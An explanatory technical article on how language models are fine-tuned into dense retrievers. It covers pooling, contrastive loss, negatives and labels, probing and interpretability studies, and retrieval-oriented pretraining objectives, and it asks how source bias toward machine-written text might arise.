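# How pretraining objectives carry over into fine-tuned retrievers, and how shortcuts arise from shared representations

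## How a language model is turned into a retriever

A retriever is the part of a search system that finds the documents in a large collection that are most likely to answer a query. Neural retrievers, also called dense retrievers, turn each query and document into a vector (a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers) and rank documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Web search uses them, and so do chatbots that look up text before answering. Developers rarely train a dense retriever from scratch. They start with a language model, called the backbone, that has already learned to predict words from a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a different task, usually with far less text, until the documents more relevant to a query have vectors more similar to the query's.

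Fine-tuning starts from what the language model learned in pretraining, and the resulting retrievers have some behaviors that nobody intended to train. Many rank machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning, a tendency known as source bias. One explanation is that a feature learned for word prediction has become a shortcut, which predicts the training labels but isn't what the task should measure. Evaluating that explanation requires some understanding of both pretraining and fine-tuning.

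### From a question to a ranking

The older way to search is to count the words that a query and a document share. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that is still widely used, scores a document by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight. It can miss a relevant passage that uses different words from the query. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) gives the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A passage that answers it mentions "the villain Sauron" but doesn't contain the words "bad guy".

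In their own retriever, DPR, a tokenizer cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special marker token in front. The tokens go into the backbone, in this case BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is a transformer, a stack of layers (twelve in this size) that each recompute every token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens in the text. The last layer outputs one vector of 768 numbers per token, so a question of ten tokens becomes ten vectors.

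A ranking needs one vector per text, and the step from many to one is pooling. Yao, Wang and Zuccon (2025), in *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning*, compare three ways to do it. With $H_t$ for the final vector of token $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens, they are

$$e_{\text{first}} = H_1, \qquad e_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t, \qquad e_{\text{last}} = H_T .$$

DPR uses the vector of the first token, a marker that has no meaning of its own and serves to collect information from the rest of the text. Contriever, which Izacard, Caron and colleagues introduced in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (2021), averages the vectors of all the tokens. RepLlama, a retriever built on Meta's Llama 2, uses the last token's vector because in a left-to-right model each vector depends only on the tokens up to that point, so only the last can carry information about the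 whole text.

The Sauron passage goes through the same steps, but DPR encodes passages with a second copy of BERT that has its own weights. The score is the dot product of the two vectors, $s(q,d) = e_q \cdot e_d$, which is found by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. The retriever ranks the passages from highest score to lowest. Some retrievers use one network for both questions and passages, and some use cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one.

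A document's vector doesn't depend on the query, so a search engine can compute all its document vectors in advance. Karpukhin and colleagues needed about 8.8 hours on eight GPUs to encode 21 million Wikipedia passages, and with the finished index their system processed 995 questions a second. A cross-encoder, which takes the query and document together as input, usually ranks better but has to run separately for every pair, so engineers mostly use it to reorder a short list of retrieved documents.

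The convenience has a side effect. A document enters every comparison with the same vector, whatever the query. Let $m$ be the average of all query vectors and $r_q$ what is particular to one query, so that $e_q = m + r_q$. Then

$$s(q,d) = m \cdot e_d + r_q \cdot e_d ,$$

and the first term depends on the document alone. It works as a fixed bonus or penalty. If a retriever favours a kind of text regardless of topic, this is the simplest place for the preference to sit.

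### What the backbone learned first

BERT was pretrained mainly with masked language modelling (MLM), which hides about 15 per cent of the tokens in a text. For each hidden token, the network uses the tokens on both sides to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token. Llama and related models are trained to predict the next token instead. They use the same loss, but each prediction is based only on the tokens to the left, and every position in the text contributes to the loss.

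Perplexity turns this loss into a measure of a single text. For a text of $N$ words,

$$\text{PPL} = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)^{-1/N} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big).$$

Text has low perplexity when a language model finds it predictable. If a model gives the four words of "the cat sat down" the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely words at every step. Replacing "down" with "sideways", which has a probability of 1/128, doubles the perplexity to 8.

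The logarithm of perplexity is the average next-word loss, so next-word pretraining amounts to lowering perplexity on the training text. MLM has no left-to-right chain of probabilities, so to score a text with BERT, researchers usually hide one word at a time and put the resulting probabilities into the same formula, which gives a substitute for perplexity. Either score depends on both the text and the model, so two models can rank the same two passages differently by predictability.

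### The contrastive loss

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, describe pretrained models such as BERT as "not ideal" for retrieval, where a single vector has to stand for a whole text. The usual remedy is contrastive fine-tuning. Each training example holds a query, a positive (a document labelled relevant to it) and several negatives (documents treated as irrelevant), and training raises the positive's score relative to the others. The standard loss for this is InfoNCE:

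$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau} + \sum_{j} e^{s(q,d_j^-)/\tau}}$$

Here $d^+$ is the positive, the $d_j^-$ are the negatives, and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how much a given difference in score counts.

Suppose $\tau = 1$, the positive (the Sauron passage) scores 2, and two negatives score 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The positive's share is therefore 0.665, and the loss is $-\ln 0.665 = 0.41$. If the positive scored 4 instead, its share would be 0.94 and the loss would be 0.07.

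The slope of the loss is $0.665 - 1 = -0.335$ with respect to the positive's score, and for each negative it equals that negative's share, 0.245 and 0.090. A training step therefore pushes the positive's score up and both negatives' scores down, the higher-scoring negative's more. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three leaves it at 0.41. The E5 retrievers of Wang and colleagues use cosine similarity and a temperature of 0.01, so cosines of 0.72, 0.71 and 0.70 would give the same loss, and very small differences in angle can decide a ranking.

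### Where the negatives and the labels come from

The negatives that take the least extra compute are passages already in memory for other queries. In a batch of, for example, 128 queries, each paired with a positive passage, every query can use the other 127 positives as in-batch negatives. Karpukhin and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. With seven negatives per question taken from elsewhere in the training set, 42.6 per cent of questions had an answer among the top five passages. With seven in-batch negatives the figure was 51.1 per cent, and with 127 it was 55.8 per cent.

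But most of these negatives are too easy. For a question about Sauron, a passage on tax law gets almost no share of the softmax, so it contributes almost no gradient. A hard negative is an irrelevant document chosen because it looks relevant, such as one that BM25 ranks highly but doesn't contain the answer. Adding one such passage per question raised DPR's score from 55.8 to 65.8. In a test with smaller batches, adding a second gave no further improvement.

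Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced ANCE in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*. In this method, the partly trained retriever searches the whole collection, and its top results, minus the labelled positives, become the next negatives. They scored retrievers by mean reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, averaged over queries, with a query counting as zero if that passage ranks below tenth. Random negatives gave 0.261, DPR's mixture of negatives 0.311, and ANCE 0.330.

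Hard negatives differ from in-batch negatives in their source as well as their difficulty. With in-batch negatives alone, the same documents serve as positives and negatives, so adding to the score for a trait that all positives share raises every score equally and leaves the loss unchanged. Hard negatives come from the unlabelled documents. If labelled and unlabelled documents differ in some trait, adding to the score for that trait can lower the loss regardless of the query.

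Most retrievers get their relevance labels from one dataset, MS MARCO. To build it, Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) sampled about a million questions from the logs of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and collected 8.8 million web passages. Bing supplied about ten passages for each question. A human editor wrote an answer from them and marked the passages used, and those marks became the relevance labels. The editors did not have to mark every useful passage, and Bajaj and colleagues call the annotation incomplete. According to *Hard Negatives or False Negatives* (2022), the passage-ranking version has about 503,000 training queries, with one or very few positives each and no passages explicitly labelled irrelevant. A "negative" in MS MARCO is a passage that no editor marked for a given question, and some negatives are good answers.

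*Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (2021) adds that the assessors saw the candidates together and picked one that contained an answer, so a label records a choice among ten passages rather than a separate judgment of each. The paper also reports the benchmark organisers' concern that pretrained models might do well on the test set by learning quirks of these labels, and that such gains would disappear under a slightly different judging scheme.

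Most results on retrieval come as NDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain. It adds up the relevance grades of the top $k$ documents, discounts each by its position, and divides by the total for the best possible order:

$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{ideal DCG@}k}$$

When a query has a single relevant document, NDCG is 1 if that document comes first, 0.63 if it comes second, 0.5 if third and 0.29 if tenth. Papers often multiply the score by 100. An unlabelled document adds nothing to the score, even if it is relevant.

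### Three training regimes

A retriever's training can stop at different stages, and comparing the resulting retrievers is the main way to find out which stage introduced a preference.

The first is the backbone with pooling added but no contrastive training, such as plain BERT or Llama. Yao and colleagues use such models as baselines for their fine-tuned descendants. Interest in the approach goes beyond baselines. *ReverseEOL* (2026), for example, is about getting better text vectors from left-to-right language models without training them. If a model of this sort favours predictable text, fine-tuning can't be the cause.

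The next stage is unsupervised contrastive training, which uses InfoNCE but no relevance labels. To train Contriever, which starts from BERT, Izacard and colleagues cut two random spans from the same document, deleted a tenth of the tokens, and used the spans as query and positive, with spans from other documents as negatives. Queries and documents therefore follow the same distribution, and no person has chosen one document over another. The unsupervised version of E5 learns from pairs that occur naturally on the web, such as a Reddit post and a comment, or a question and an upvoted answer. Wang and colleagues gathered 1.3 billion pairs and kept the roughly 270 million whose passage an initial model ranked in the top two against a million random ones. Calling this "unsupervised" is slightly loose, since upvotes are a kind of human judgement. They also removed web passages with high perplexity,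 so predictability affected the choice of E5's training data even though it isn't part of the loss.

These models work as retrievers. The base-size unsupervised E5 model averages an NDCG@10 of 42.9 over 15 datasets from BEIR, a collection of retrieval tests, compared with 41.7 for BM25 and 36.0 for Contriever.

The third regime is relevance supervision, which fine-tunes the model on query-document pairs that people have labelled relevant. Training on MS MARCO raises Contriever's score on Natural Questions from 25.4 to 49.8. Xiong and colleagues also used this regime when they trained a retriever with ANCE, fine-tuning RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, directly on MS MARCO.

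*Efficiently Teaching an Effective Dense Retriever with Balanced Topic Aware Sampling* (Hofstätter, Lin and colleagues, 2021) trains a retriever called TAS-B, starting from DistilBERT, a six-layer compressed BERT. Two stronger but slower teacher models first score the passages, and TAS-B learns from these scores rather than directly from the yes-or-no relevance labels. It is trained to reproduce the margin between the scores of a relevant and a non-relevant passage, and the loss is the squared difference between its own margin and the teachers'. The teachers' ordering almost always agrees with the human labels, so the labels still shape the result indirectly.

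Studies of source bias often use ANCE and TAS-B. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) point out that neither has an unsupervised stage to examine, which makes it impossible to separate what came with the model from what training on MS MARCO added. Contriever and E5 are much better suited to this question because they exist both with and without supervised fine-tuning.

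### Backbones in 2025 and 2026

Many newer retrievers are built from left-to-right language models instead of BERT. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) fine-tunes two sizes of Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba, with InfoNCE and seven hard negatives per example, plus in-batch negatives for the retrieval tasks. *Embedding-based In-Context Prompt Training for Enhancing LLMs as Text Encoders* (2026) cites Nvidia's NV-Embed and Google's Gemini Embedding, both made from large language models. Smaller projects do this too. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a family of Romanian models, turns its own 160-million and 560-million-parameter language models into embedding models using about 1.2 million text pairs and only in-batch negatives. The training updates the whole model, not just a layer on top.

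Controlled experiments still use older models. Xion and Nejdl (2026) test E5, Contriever and a third BERT-sized family, because those are the models with usable checkpoints from before relevance supervision. It is unclear whether evidence from BERT-sized retrievers applies to one built on Qwen3, whose pretraining minimised perplexity in the strict sense.

In all of these systems, perplexity relates to the pretraining objective. The InfoNCE loss used in fine-tuning compares the score of a positive with the scores of some negatives, and has no term for how predictable a text is. This leaves open why a retriever's score might depend on perplexity.

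## Which pretrained features a retriever keeps

A retriever starts with its backbone's pretrained weights, which fine-tuning then changes. Saying that it has kept a feature of text, such as how predictable a passage is, can mean three things: that the feature is decodable, meaning its value can be worked out from the retriever's vectors; that the retriever's score depends on the feature; or that the feature came from pretraining. Papers on retrievers often move from one of these claims to another, although each needs its own evidence.

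### What each claim needs

Researchers show that a feature is decodable by freezing the retriever and training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the feature from the retriever's vectors. If the probe does better than chance on new texts, the vectors contain the information. Most probes are linear, which means they only multiply the numbers in a vector by learned weights and add the results. A more powerful probe might learn to compute the feature itself, and its success would then be little evidence about the retriever.

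Dependence requires an intervention: change the feature, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the score moves. If a feature lies along one direction $u$ of the final vectors (with $u$ of length one), the effect follows from the dot product. Deleting that direction from a document's vector lowers the score by

$$(e_q \cdot u)(e_d \cdot u).$$

A feature can be easy to read in every document and still contribute nothing to the documents' scores if the queries have no component along $u$. If the average query has a component along $u$, the feature raises or lowers documents' scores regardless of topic.

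A feature's origin is the hardest thing to establish. A feature that is much harder to read in the backbone than in the retriever comes at least partly from fine-tuning. But even when a feature is equally readable in both, fine-tuning may have made the score depend on it. The cleanest test is to vary the pretraining and keep the fine-tuning the same, as experiments with different pretraining objectives do.

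### Two features followed into the score

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *MultiContrievers*, come close to testing all three claims on a single feature. They applied Contriever's unsupervised training to 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. They then used compression to measure how easily a probe could recover a person's gender and occupation from the vector of a biography. Sending the recorded genders of 1,000 people, male or female, takes 1,000 bits with no other information. If a probe that learns as it goes cuts this to 100 bits, the compression is 10.

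Compression for gender was 9 to 47 per cent higher in the retrievers than in their backbones, and compression for occupation was 19 to 38 per cent higher, although the retrievers were trained without labels for either. Compression varied widely among the backbones but was similar across the retrievers, which suggests that retrievers do not simply inherit it from their backbones.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues then erased gender from the vectors by finding the directions that a linear classifier used to predict it and projecting them out. Compression fell to 1.4, where 1 means no gender information. NDCG@10 dropped by about 5 points on queries that specify a gender, such as one asking for the first female prime minister of Finland, and didn't change on other queries about people. The score therefore depends on gender when the query specifies it. But the retrievers also performed unequally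 on queries about men and queries about women, and this gap was as large after the erasure as before. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspect that the queries or the document collection cause it. Someone who had seen only the probe results would probably have attributed the gap to gender information in the vectors, and it is easy to make the same mistake with source bias.

Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024), in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, studied a simpler feature, the number of times a document contains a query word. Because they regard probing as correlational, they used activation patching on TAS-B instead. For the query "average snowfall nyc", they made two copies of a document, one ending in an extra "snowfall" and the other in a filler word. They ran the retriever on both, then ran the filler copy again with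 one internal activation pasted in from the "snowfall" run. A result of 1 means the pasted activation raised the score to that of the "snowfall" copy, and 0 means it didn't change the score.

By patching TAS-B, Chen and colleagues found a group of attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that detect repeated words in early layers and pass the result to later ones. *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (2025) reproduced most of this and found that the information ends up in the marker token's vector, which TAS-B uses for scoring. This is good evidence that TAS-B's scores depend on these heads, though Chen and colleagues picked the 100 queries whose scores moved most. They didn't patch TAS-B's backbone, DistilBERT, so their results don't show whether the heads already detected repeated words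 before fine-tuning.

### The claim that fine-tuning adds no knowledge

In *Dense Passage Retrieval*, Reichman and Heck (2024) make the much broader argument that turning BERT into DPR changes how the network accesses its knowledge but adds none, so a retriever can only find material covered by its backbone's existing knowledge.

Their main evidence is a linear probe. For questions from Natural Questions, the probe received the vectors of the question, the relevant passage and one to four hard negatives, and had to pick out the relevant passage. At the last layer, its accuracy in per cent was:

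| Passages to choose from | Guessing | BERT | DPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 84 | 82 |
| 3 | 33 | 73 | 71 |
| 4 | 25 | 66 | 63 |
| 5 | 20 | 61 | 56 |

BERT without retrieval training did slightly better than DPR. Reichman and Heck concluded that pretraining had already given BERT the ability to tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025. They had to reconstruct much of the setup, and their accuracies were 10 to 15 points lower, but BERT and DPR again did about equally well. They reported 50 to 60 per cent accuracy for both models but not the number of passages. That range would be close to chance with two passages and two and a half to three times chance with five. If accuracy fell by a similar amount for each number of passages, the range fits three or four passages best. The pattern also held on MS MARCO, and Contriever's accuracy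 was close to that of a BERT model with the same mean pooling.

The original claim did not hold for RepLlama, whose accuracy in the deeper layers was 18 to 22 per cent better than Llama's. It also did not hold for DPR's passage encoder, which often did worse than plain BERT. Yao and colleagues conclude that whether the claim holds depends on the architecture.

### What the probe can measure

There is a more basic problem, which is visible in the formula for the probe that Yao and colleagues used. It joins the query vector $q$ and the passage vectors $p_1,\dots,p_N$ end to end and gives the passage in slot $i$ the score

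$$u_i = a_i \cdot q + \sum_{j} B_{ij} \cdot p_j + b_i ,$$

where the $a_i$, $B_{ij}$ and $b_i$ are learned weights. The query and the passages sit in separate terms. Nothing multiplies one by the other, so the probe can't compute $q \cdot p_i$ or any other measure of how well they match.

Given one passage about Sauron and one about tax law, a probe should score the Sauron passage higher for a question about Tolkien and the tax passage higher for a question about deductions. In this probe, though, changing the question shifts $u_1 - u_2$ by the same amount whichever passage is in which slot, so the question can make the probe favour a slot but not a particular passage.

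If the relevant passage is equally likely to be in any slot, a push towards a slot is useless. The training loss is convex for a linear probe, so averaging a best solution over all orderings of the slots gives another best solution, one that treats every slot alike. Whatever adds equally to all the scores then cancels in the softmax, and what remains is

$$u_i = w \cdot p_i .$$

The query no longer affects the ranking, so this probe can only give each passage a fixed score and pick the highest. This beats guessing only if the average vector of the positives differs from that of the hard negatives. If the two averages are equal, the best $w$ is zero.

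Reichman and Heck give no formula for their probe, but they describe a linear classifier on the same inputs. It scored at chance on layer 0, where the marker token's vector is identical for every text. If they used that vector, as DPR does, the probe could have beaten chance there only by exploiting the passages' slots, so they had presumably shuffled the passages.

The accuracy of 84 per cent shows that positives and hard negatives in Natural Questions differ in some general way that has little to do with the question, and that this difference is already detectable in BERT's vectors. Such a difference in training data is called an artifact. The accuracies don't identify the property involved, but positives might, for example, define their subject more often. A retriever could learn the artifact as a prior about what relevant documents look like, which is one of the proposed explanations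 of source bias.

The result is poor evidence that BERT can identify which passage answers a question. Reichman and Heck also ran untuned BERT and DPR on the full 21 million Wikipedia passages. For "who is the bad guy in lord of the rings", BERT's top five included *The Sword of Shannara* and a video game, *Ys I & II*, while DPR returned two passages on Saruman, then one each on Sauron, Morgoth and Legolas. Fine-tuning clearly improved matching a great deal, and a probe that can't match questions to passages can't detect that improvement. A fairer test would use $u_i = q^\top M p_i$, with a learned matrix $M$, to measure how much of that ability a linear map can recover from untuned BERT.

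RepLlama's gain also has two possible explanations. Training on relevance labels may have strengthened the general difference between positive and negative passages. Or it may only have moved existing information to the end-of-text token, since Llama's pretraining objective did not specifically require that token to summarize the passage.

The fact-removal experiment has the same weakness. Reichman and Heck took 284 questions, had GPT-4 write a false version of each fact, and used three editing methods to overwrite the facts in BERT. They counted a fact as gone when the probe no longer picked the right passage. After DPR training, 81 to 100 per cent of the removed facts were still missing. This is weak evidence that fine-tuning can't put knowledge back, because the probe couldn't have detected a fact in the first place. The edits may have only disturbed the passage vectors. Yao and colleagues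 left this experiment out of their reproduction.

### Counting active neurons

The remaining evidence for the claim comes from neuron attribution, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the output. The method scales a neuron's weight $w$ from zero up to its actual value and adds up the resulting changes in the output $P$:

$$\text{Attr}(w) = w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha .$$

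Reichman and Heck called a neuron active if its attribution was at least a tenth of the largest attribution. DPR had many more active neurons than BERT, with 533 against 100 for the *Lord of the Rings* question. Most of the increase was in the intermediate sublayers. In an earlier theory of transformers, these sublayers act as keys to information stored in the output sublayers. Reichman and Heck inferred that DPR has more keys to the same information, and called this decentralisation.

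Yao and colleagues found an increase of 32 to 41 per cent in DPR's intermediate layers, but a decrease in both Contriever and RepLlama. They suggest that pooling is responsible, because averaging over all tokens leaves less need for specialised neurons. That may be right, but Contriever, unlike DPR, was also trained without relevance labels, so the comparison can't separate the effect of pooling from the effect of labels.

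The relative threshold is a further reason for caution, because a rise in the count of active neurons can mean that one dominant neuron got weaker. Suppose three neurons have attributions of 10, 0.9 and 0.8. The threshold is a tenth of the largest, or 1, so one neuron is active. If the largest falls to 7 and the others don't change, the threshold falls to 0.7 and all three are active. Reichman and Heck got similar results with other thresholds, but those were also fractions of the maximum. Yao and colleagues themselves doubt that the method is reliable for dense retrieval. A count of neurons also doesn't identify any feature of the text, so it can't show that a particular feature was decodable, used or inherited.

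### Reading vectors as words

Another way to examine a retriever is to reuse a part of the backbone that fine-tuning never touches. In pretraining, BERT's final vectors go through an output layer, the MLM head, that turns each into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{v_i \cdot g(h)}}{\sum_j e^{v_j \cdot g(h)}} ,$$

where $h$ is the final vector, $v_i$ is the stored vector of token $i$, and $g$ is a small extra layer. A retriever has no use for the head, so developers drop it. Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022), in *What Are You Token About?*, put it back and fed it DPR's finished question and passage vectors.

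Although the head had not been trained on such vectors, its top words for "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme court?" included "justices" and the answer, "nine". Of the words that a question shares with its relevant passage, 63 per cent were among the top 20 for the question vector and 53 per cent among the top 20 for the passage vector. With BERT before fine-tuning, the figures were 16 and 8 per cent.

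The head, which maps vectors to words, was trained only during pretraining, so the directions that represent words must have survived fine-tuning. Fine-tuning mostly determines which words a vector emphasises. DPR's passage vectors in particular emphasise the words that a question about the passage is likely to contain.

It is not certain that the score depends on these word directions. DPR fails to find the right passage for "Where was Michael Jack born?", and "michael" ranks low among the words read from that passage's vector. Ram and colleagues call this token amnesia. To fix it, they added to each question and passage vector the directions that the head decodes as the text's own words, with more weight for rare ones. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about named things, the share of questions with an answer in the top 20 passages rose from 49.7 to 65.4 per cent.

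Writing $x_q$ and $x_d$ for the added parts, however, the new score is

$$(e_q + x_q)\cdot(e_d + x_d) = e_q \cdot e_d + e_q \cdot x_d + x_q \cdot e_d + x_q \cdot x_d .$$

The last term rewards shared words without using the retriever's vectors, so part of the gain could come from adding ordinary word matching to DPR. The choice of directions makes some difference, because using BERT's stored word vectors instead lowered the score by 3.4 points. Removing word directions from the vectors would have been a more direct test than adding more.

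Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, found similar behaviour in eight embedding models made from left-to-right language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. For "What diseases are parrots prone to?", "disease" and "birds" ranked highly. Before adaptation, the same backbones gave mostly words like "and" and "the". Most of the difference between the embedding models' vectors and the backbones' vectors lay along the first principal component of the backbone's vectors. Subtracting a fixed amount of that component from the backbone's vectors brought the content words to the top without any training.

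This is the best evidence so far that pretraining supplied a feature, because the content words were already in the backbone, hidden by a large component common to all texts. It doesn't show that those words drive the ranking, because adding the same vector to every document adds the same number to every dot product with a given query and leaves the order unchanged. Such a shift can affect a ranking only if it also changes the query vectors or if the retriever uses cosine similarity. Nie and colleagues say they couldn't match the trained models' performance by adjusting this component alone.

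They also tested models with fewer than a billion parameters, and most didn't show the effect. Contriever and E5 were among those that didn't, so reading vectors as words doesn't help with two of the retrievers best suited to studying where source bias comes from.

### Sparse autoencoders

An output layer can only reveal features that correspond to words, and predictability isn't one. A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of features instead. It is a small network that rewrites a vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary,

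$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j w_j ,$$

with nearly all the $z_j$ equal to zero, and its training minimises the error of the reconstruction. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describe what they have in common.

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained a sparse autoencoder on 8.8 million passage vectors from SimLM, a retriever fine-tuned from a BERT-like model. Given only descriptions of the active features and their strengths, people correctly predicted more than 90 per cent of the time which of two passages SimLM would rank higher. So the features are decodable and track the ranking, but they don't capture everything that affects it. SimLM's mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO was 0.411 with the original vectors, 0.328 with vectors rebuilt from about 32 features each, and 0.371 with 128.

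*Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether similarity scores in a large version of E5 depend on the features that a query and a document share. Erasing those features' directions from the document's vector lowered the similarity on all seven datasets, and keeping only those directions raised it. Features active in the document but not shared with the query had the opposite effect on average. The score therefore depends on these directions, but the formula for deleting a direction makes this unsurprising, because the features were selected for being active in both the query and the document. *Xetrieval* did not compare E5 with its backbone.

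*Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained autoencoders on the token vectors of frozen retrievers, taken before pooling, using ordinary web text and no relevance labels. It then treated the 32,768 features as words and ranked documents with BM25. About a third of the features stand for particular words, such as "bridge". A tenth are narrow concepts, such as buying, and most of the rest are broad topics, such as archaeology.

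On the BEIR tests, Contriever's features reached an average NDCG@10 of 0.474, compared with 0.415 for Contriever's own vectors. The difference was far larger on LIMIT, a test built to defeat retrievers that use one vector per text. Contriever's own ranking put 2.65 per cent of the relevant documents in the top 20, while its features put 51 per cent there. The retriever's token vectors evidently held a lot of decodable information that its score did not use.

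The same procedure on BERT without fine-tuning averaged only 0.245 on BEIR, so pretraining alone doesn't produce features that work this well for search. The gap between BERT and Contriever varies a lot by task. BERT's features scored 0.711 to Contriever's 0.860 on finding duplicate Quora questions, but 0.083 to 0.366 on MS MARCO. This Contriever had undergone both unsupervised contrastive training and fine-tuning on MS MARCO's relevance labels, and the comparison can't show how much each added.

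## Whether a different pretraining objective gives a different retriever

If two backbones differ only in their pretraining objective and then go through the same contrastive fine-tuning, any remaining difference between the two retrievers must come from pretraining or from chance, which repeated runs can measure. This test compares how the retrievers rank documents, so it does not require a probe or a theory of where features are located in the vectors.

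Ready-made backbones rarely differ in only one way. BERT and Llama have different objectives, but Llama is also far larger, was trained on far more text, and uses left-to-right attention where BERT's is bidirectional. Even a lab that trains both kinds of model can't fully separate the objective from the attention pattern, because next-word prediction needs left-to-right attention. If the model could attend to the next word, it would only have to copy it. MLM works with either pattern, so a left-to-right MLM model would be a useful third case, but the matched studies of 2025 trained only bidirectional MLM models.

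Two models pretrained on the same amount of text can get different amounts of training. A 1,000-token passage gives a next-word model 999 predictions to learn from and BERT about 150.

### Objectives built for retrieval

The early experiments of this kind aimed to improve retrievers rather than explain them. In *Condenser*, Gao and Callan (2021) noted that in most of BERT's middle layers, the marker token that DPR uses for pooling behaves much like any other token, and the other tokens don't attend to it. It draws broadly on the whole text only in the last layer. Gao and Callan argued that many fine-tuning updates therefore go toward rearranging attention, and that BERT lacks what they called structural readiness.

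Condenser keeps the task of guessing hidden words but changes the route by which information reaches the guess. It splits BERT's twelve layers into six early and six late ones, and adds a two-layer head whose input is

$$[\,h_{\text{marker}}^{\text{late}};\ h_1^{\text{early}}, \dots, h_T^{\text{early}}\,].$$

The head receives the ordinary tokens' vectors from layer six and the marker's vector from layer twelve. Information computed in the late layers reaches the head only through the marker's vector, so training pushes that vector to summarise the text. A second, ordinary MLM loss on the last layer protects BERT's weights from the untrained head. Gao and Callan discard the head before fine-tuning, which leaves a network with exactly BERT's architecture.

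After the same fine-tuning on all half a million MS MARCO training queries, mean reciprocal rank was 0.309 for BERT and 0.338 for Condenser, an advantage of 0.029. With only 1,000 queries, the advantage was 0.036. It shrank more on Natural Questions. With 1,000 training questions, BERT retrieved an answer in the top 20 passages for 66.6 per cent of test questions and Condenser for 72.7 per cent. With all of the roughly 60,000 training questions, the figures were 78.4 and 80.1 per cent. More fine-tuning seems to reduce the effect of pretraining without removing it. The comparison has a flaw, because Condenser started from BERT's weights and then made eight more passes over BERT's training text, while the BERT baseline had no such extra training.

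Gao and Callan also measured how widely the marker spreads its attention in each layer, before and after fine-tuning. The pattern changed drastically in BERT but only a little in Condenser. This is decent evidence that a retriever can inherit a way of gathering information from its pretraining, although it doesn't show which information the retriever gathers.

Condenser's head can decode the marker's vector, but MLM does not make the dot product of two such vectors meaningful. *Unsupervised Corpus Aware Language Model Pre-training for Dense Passage Retrieval* (Gao and Callan, 2021) addresses this with coCondenser, which adds a contrastive loss much like Contriever's, with random spans from the same document as positives. With hard negatives in fine-tuning, mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO rose from 0.366 for Condenser to 0.382 for coCondenser. For this test, though, the new stage also trained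 on MS MARCO's own web text, while Condenser was pretrained only on Wikipedia and books, so the difference in text may account for some of the gain.

*RetroMAE* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) makes rebuilding a text so hard that the model has to rely on the pooled vector. A BERT-sized encoder reads the text with 30 per cent of its tokens hidden and outputs the marker's vector as the pooled vector. A single-layer decoder then rebuilds the text from that vector and a more heavily masked copy. In the version that worked best, the decoder rebuilds every token, using a separate random sample of the other tokens for each one. The encoder keeps its ordinary MLM loss throughout.

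After identical fine-tuning, mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO was 0.317 for BERT, 0.336 for Condenser and 0.355 for RetroMAE. On 18 BEIR datasets not used in fine-tuning, average NDCG@10 was 0.371 for BERT and 0.452 for RetroMAE. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two successors that beat BERT on general language tests, retrieved about as well as BERT on these datasets, scoring 0.368 and 0.378.

The best-controlled comparisons in this group of papers are Xiao and colleagues' ablations, which keep the text, network and fine-tuning the same. Raising the share of tokens hidden from the decoder from 15 to 50 per cent raised mean reciprocal rank from 0.350 to 0.355, but hiding 90 per cent lowered it to 0.351. Hiding 90 per cent from the encoder lowered the score further, to 0.337, presumably because too little text was left to summarise. The objective does affect the results, but these effects are small compared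 with the difference between RetroMAE and BERT. Training on MS MARCO's passages also raised RetroMAE's score from 0.382 to 0.393 under a stronger fine-tuning method, which supports the suspicion about coCondenser.

### Masked words against next words

All three of these methods add something to MLM. Comparing MLM with next-word prediction requires two models trained from scratch. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained such pairs, called the Ettin suite, at six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The models in each pair share their data, layer sizes and training schedule, and differ only in objective and attention pattern. Most were trained on about 2 trillion tokens, and the largest pair on a third of that.

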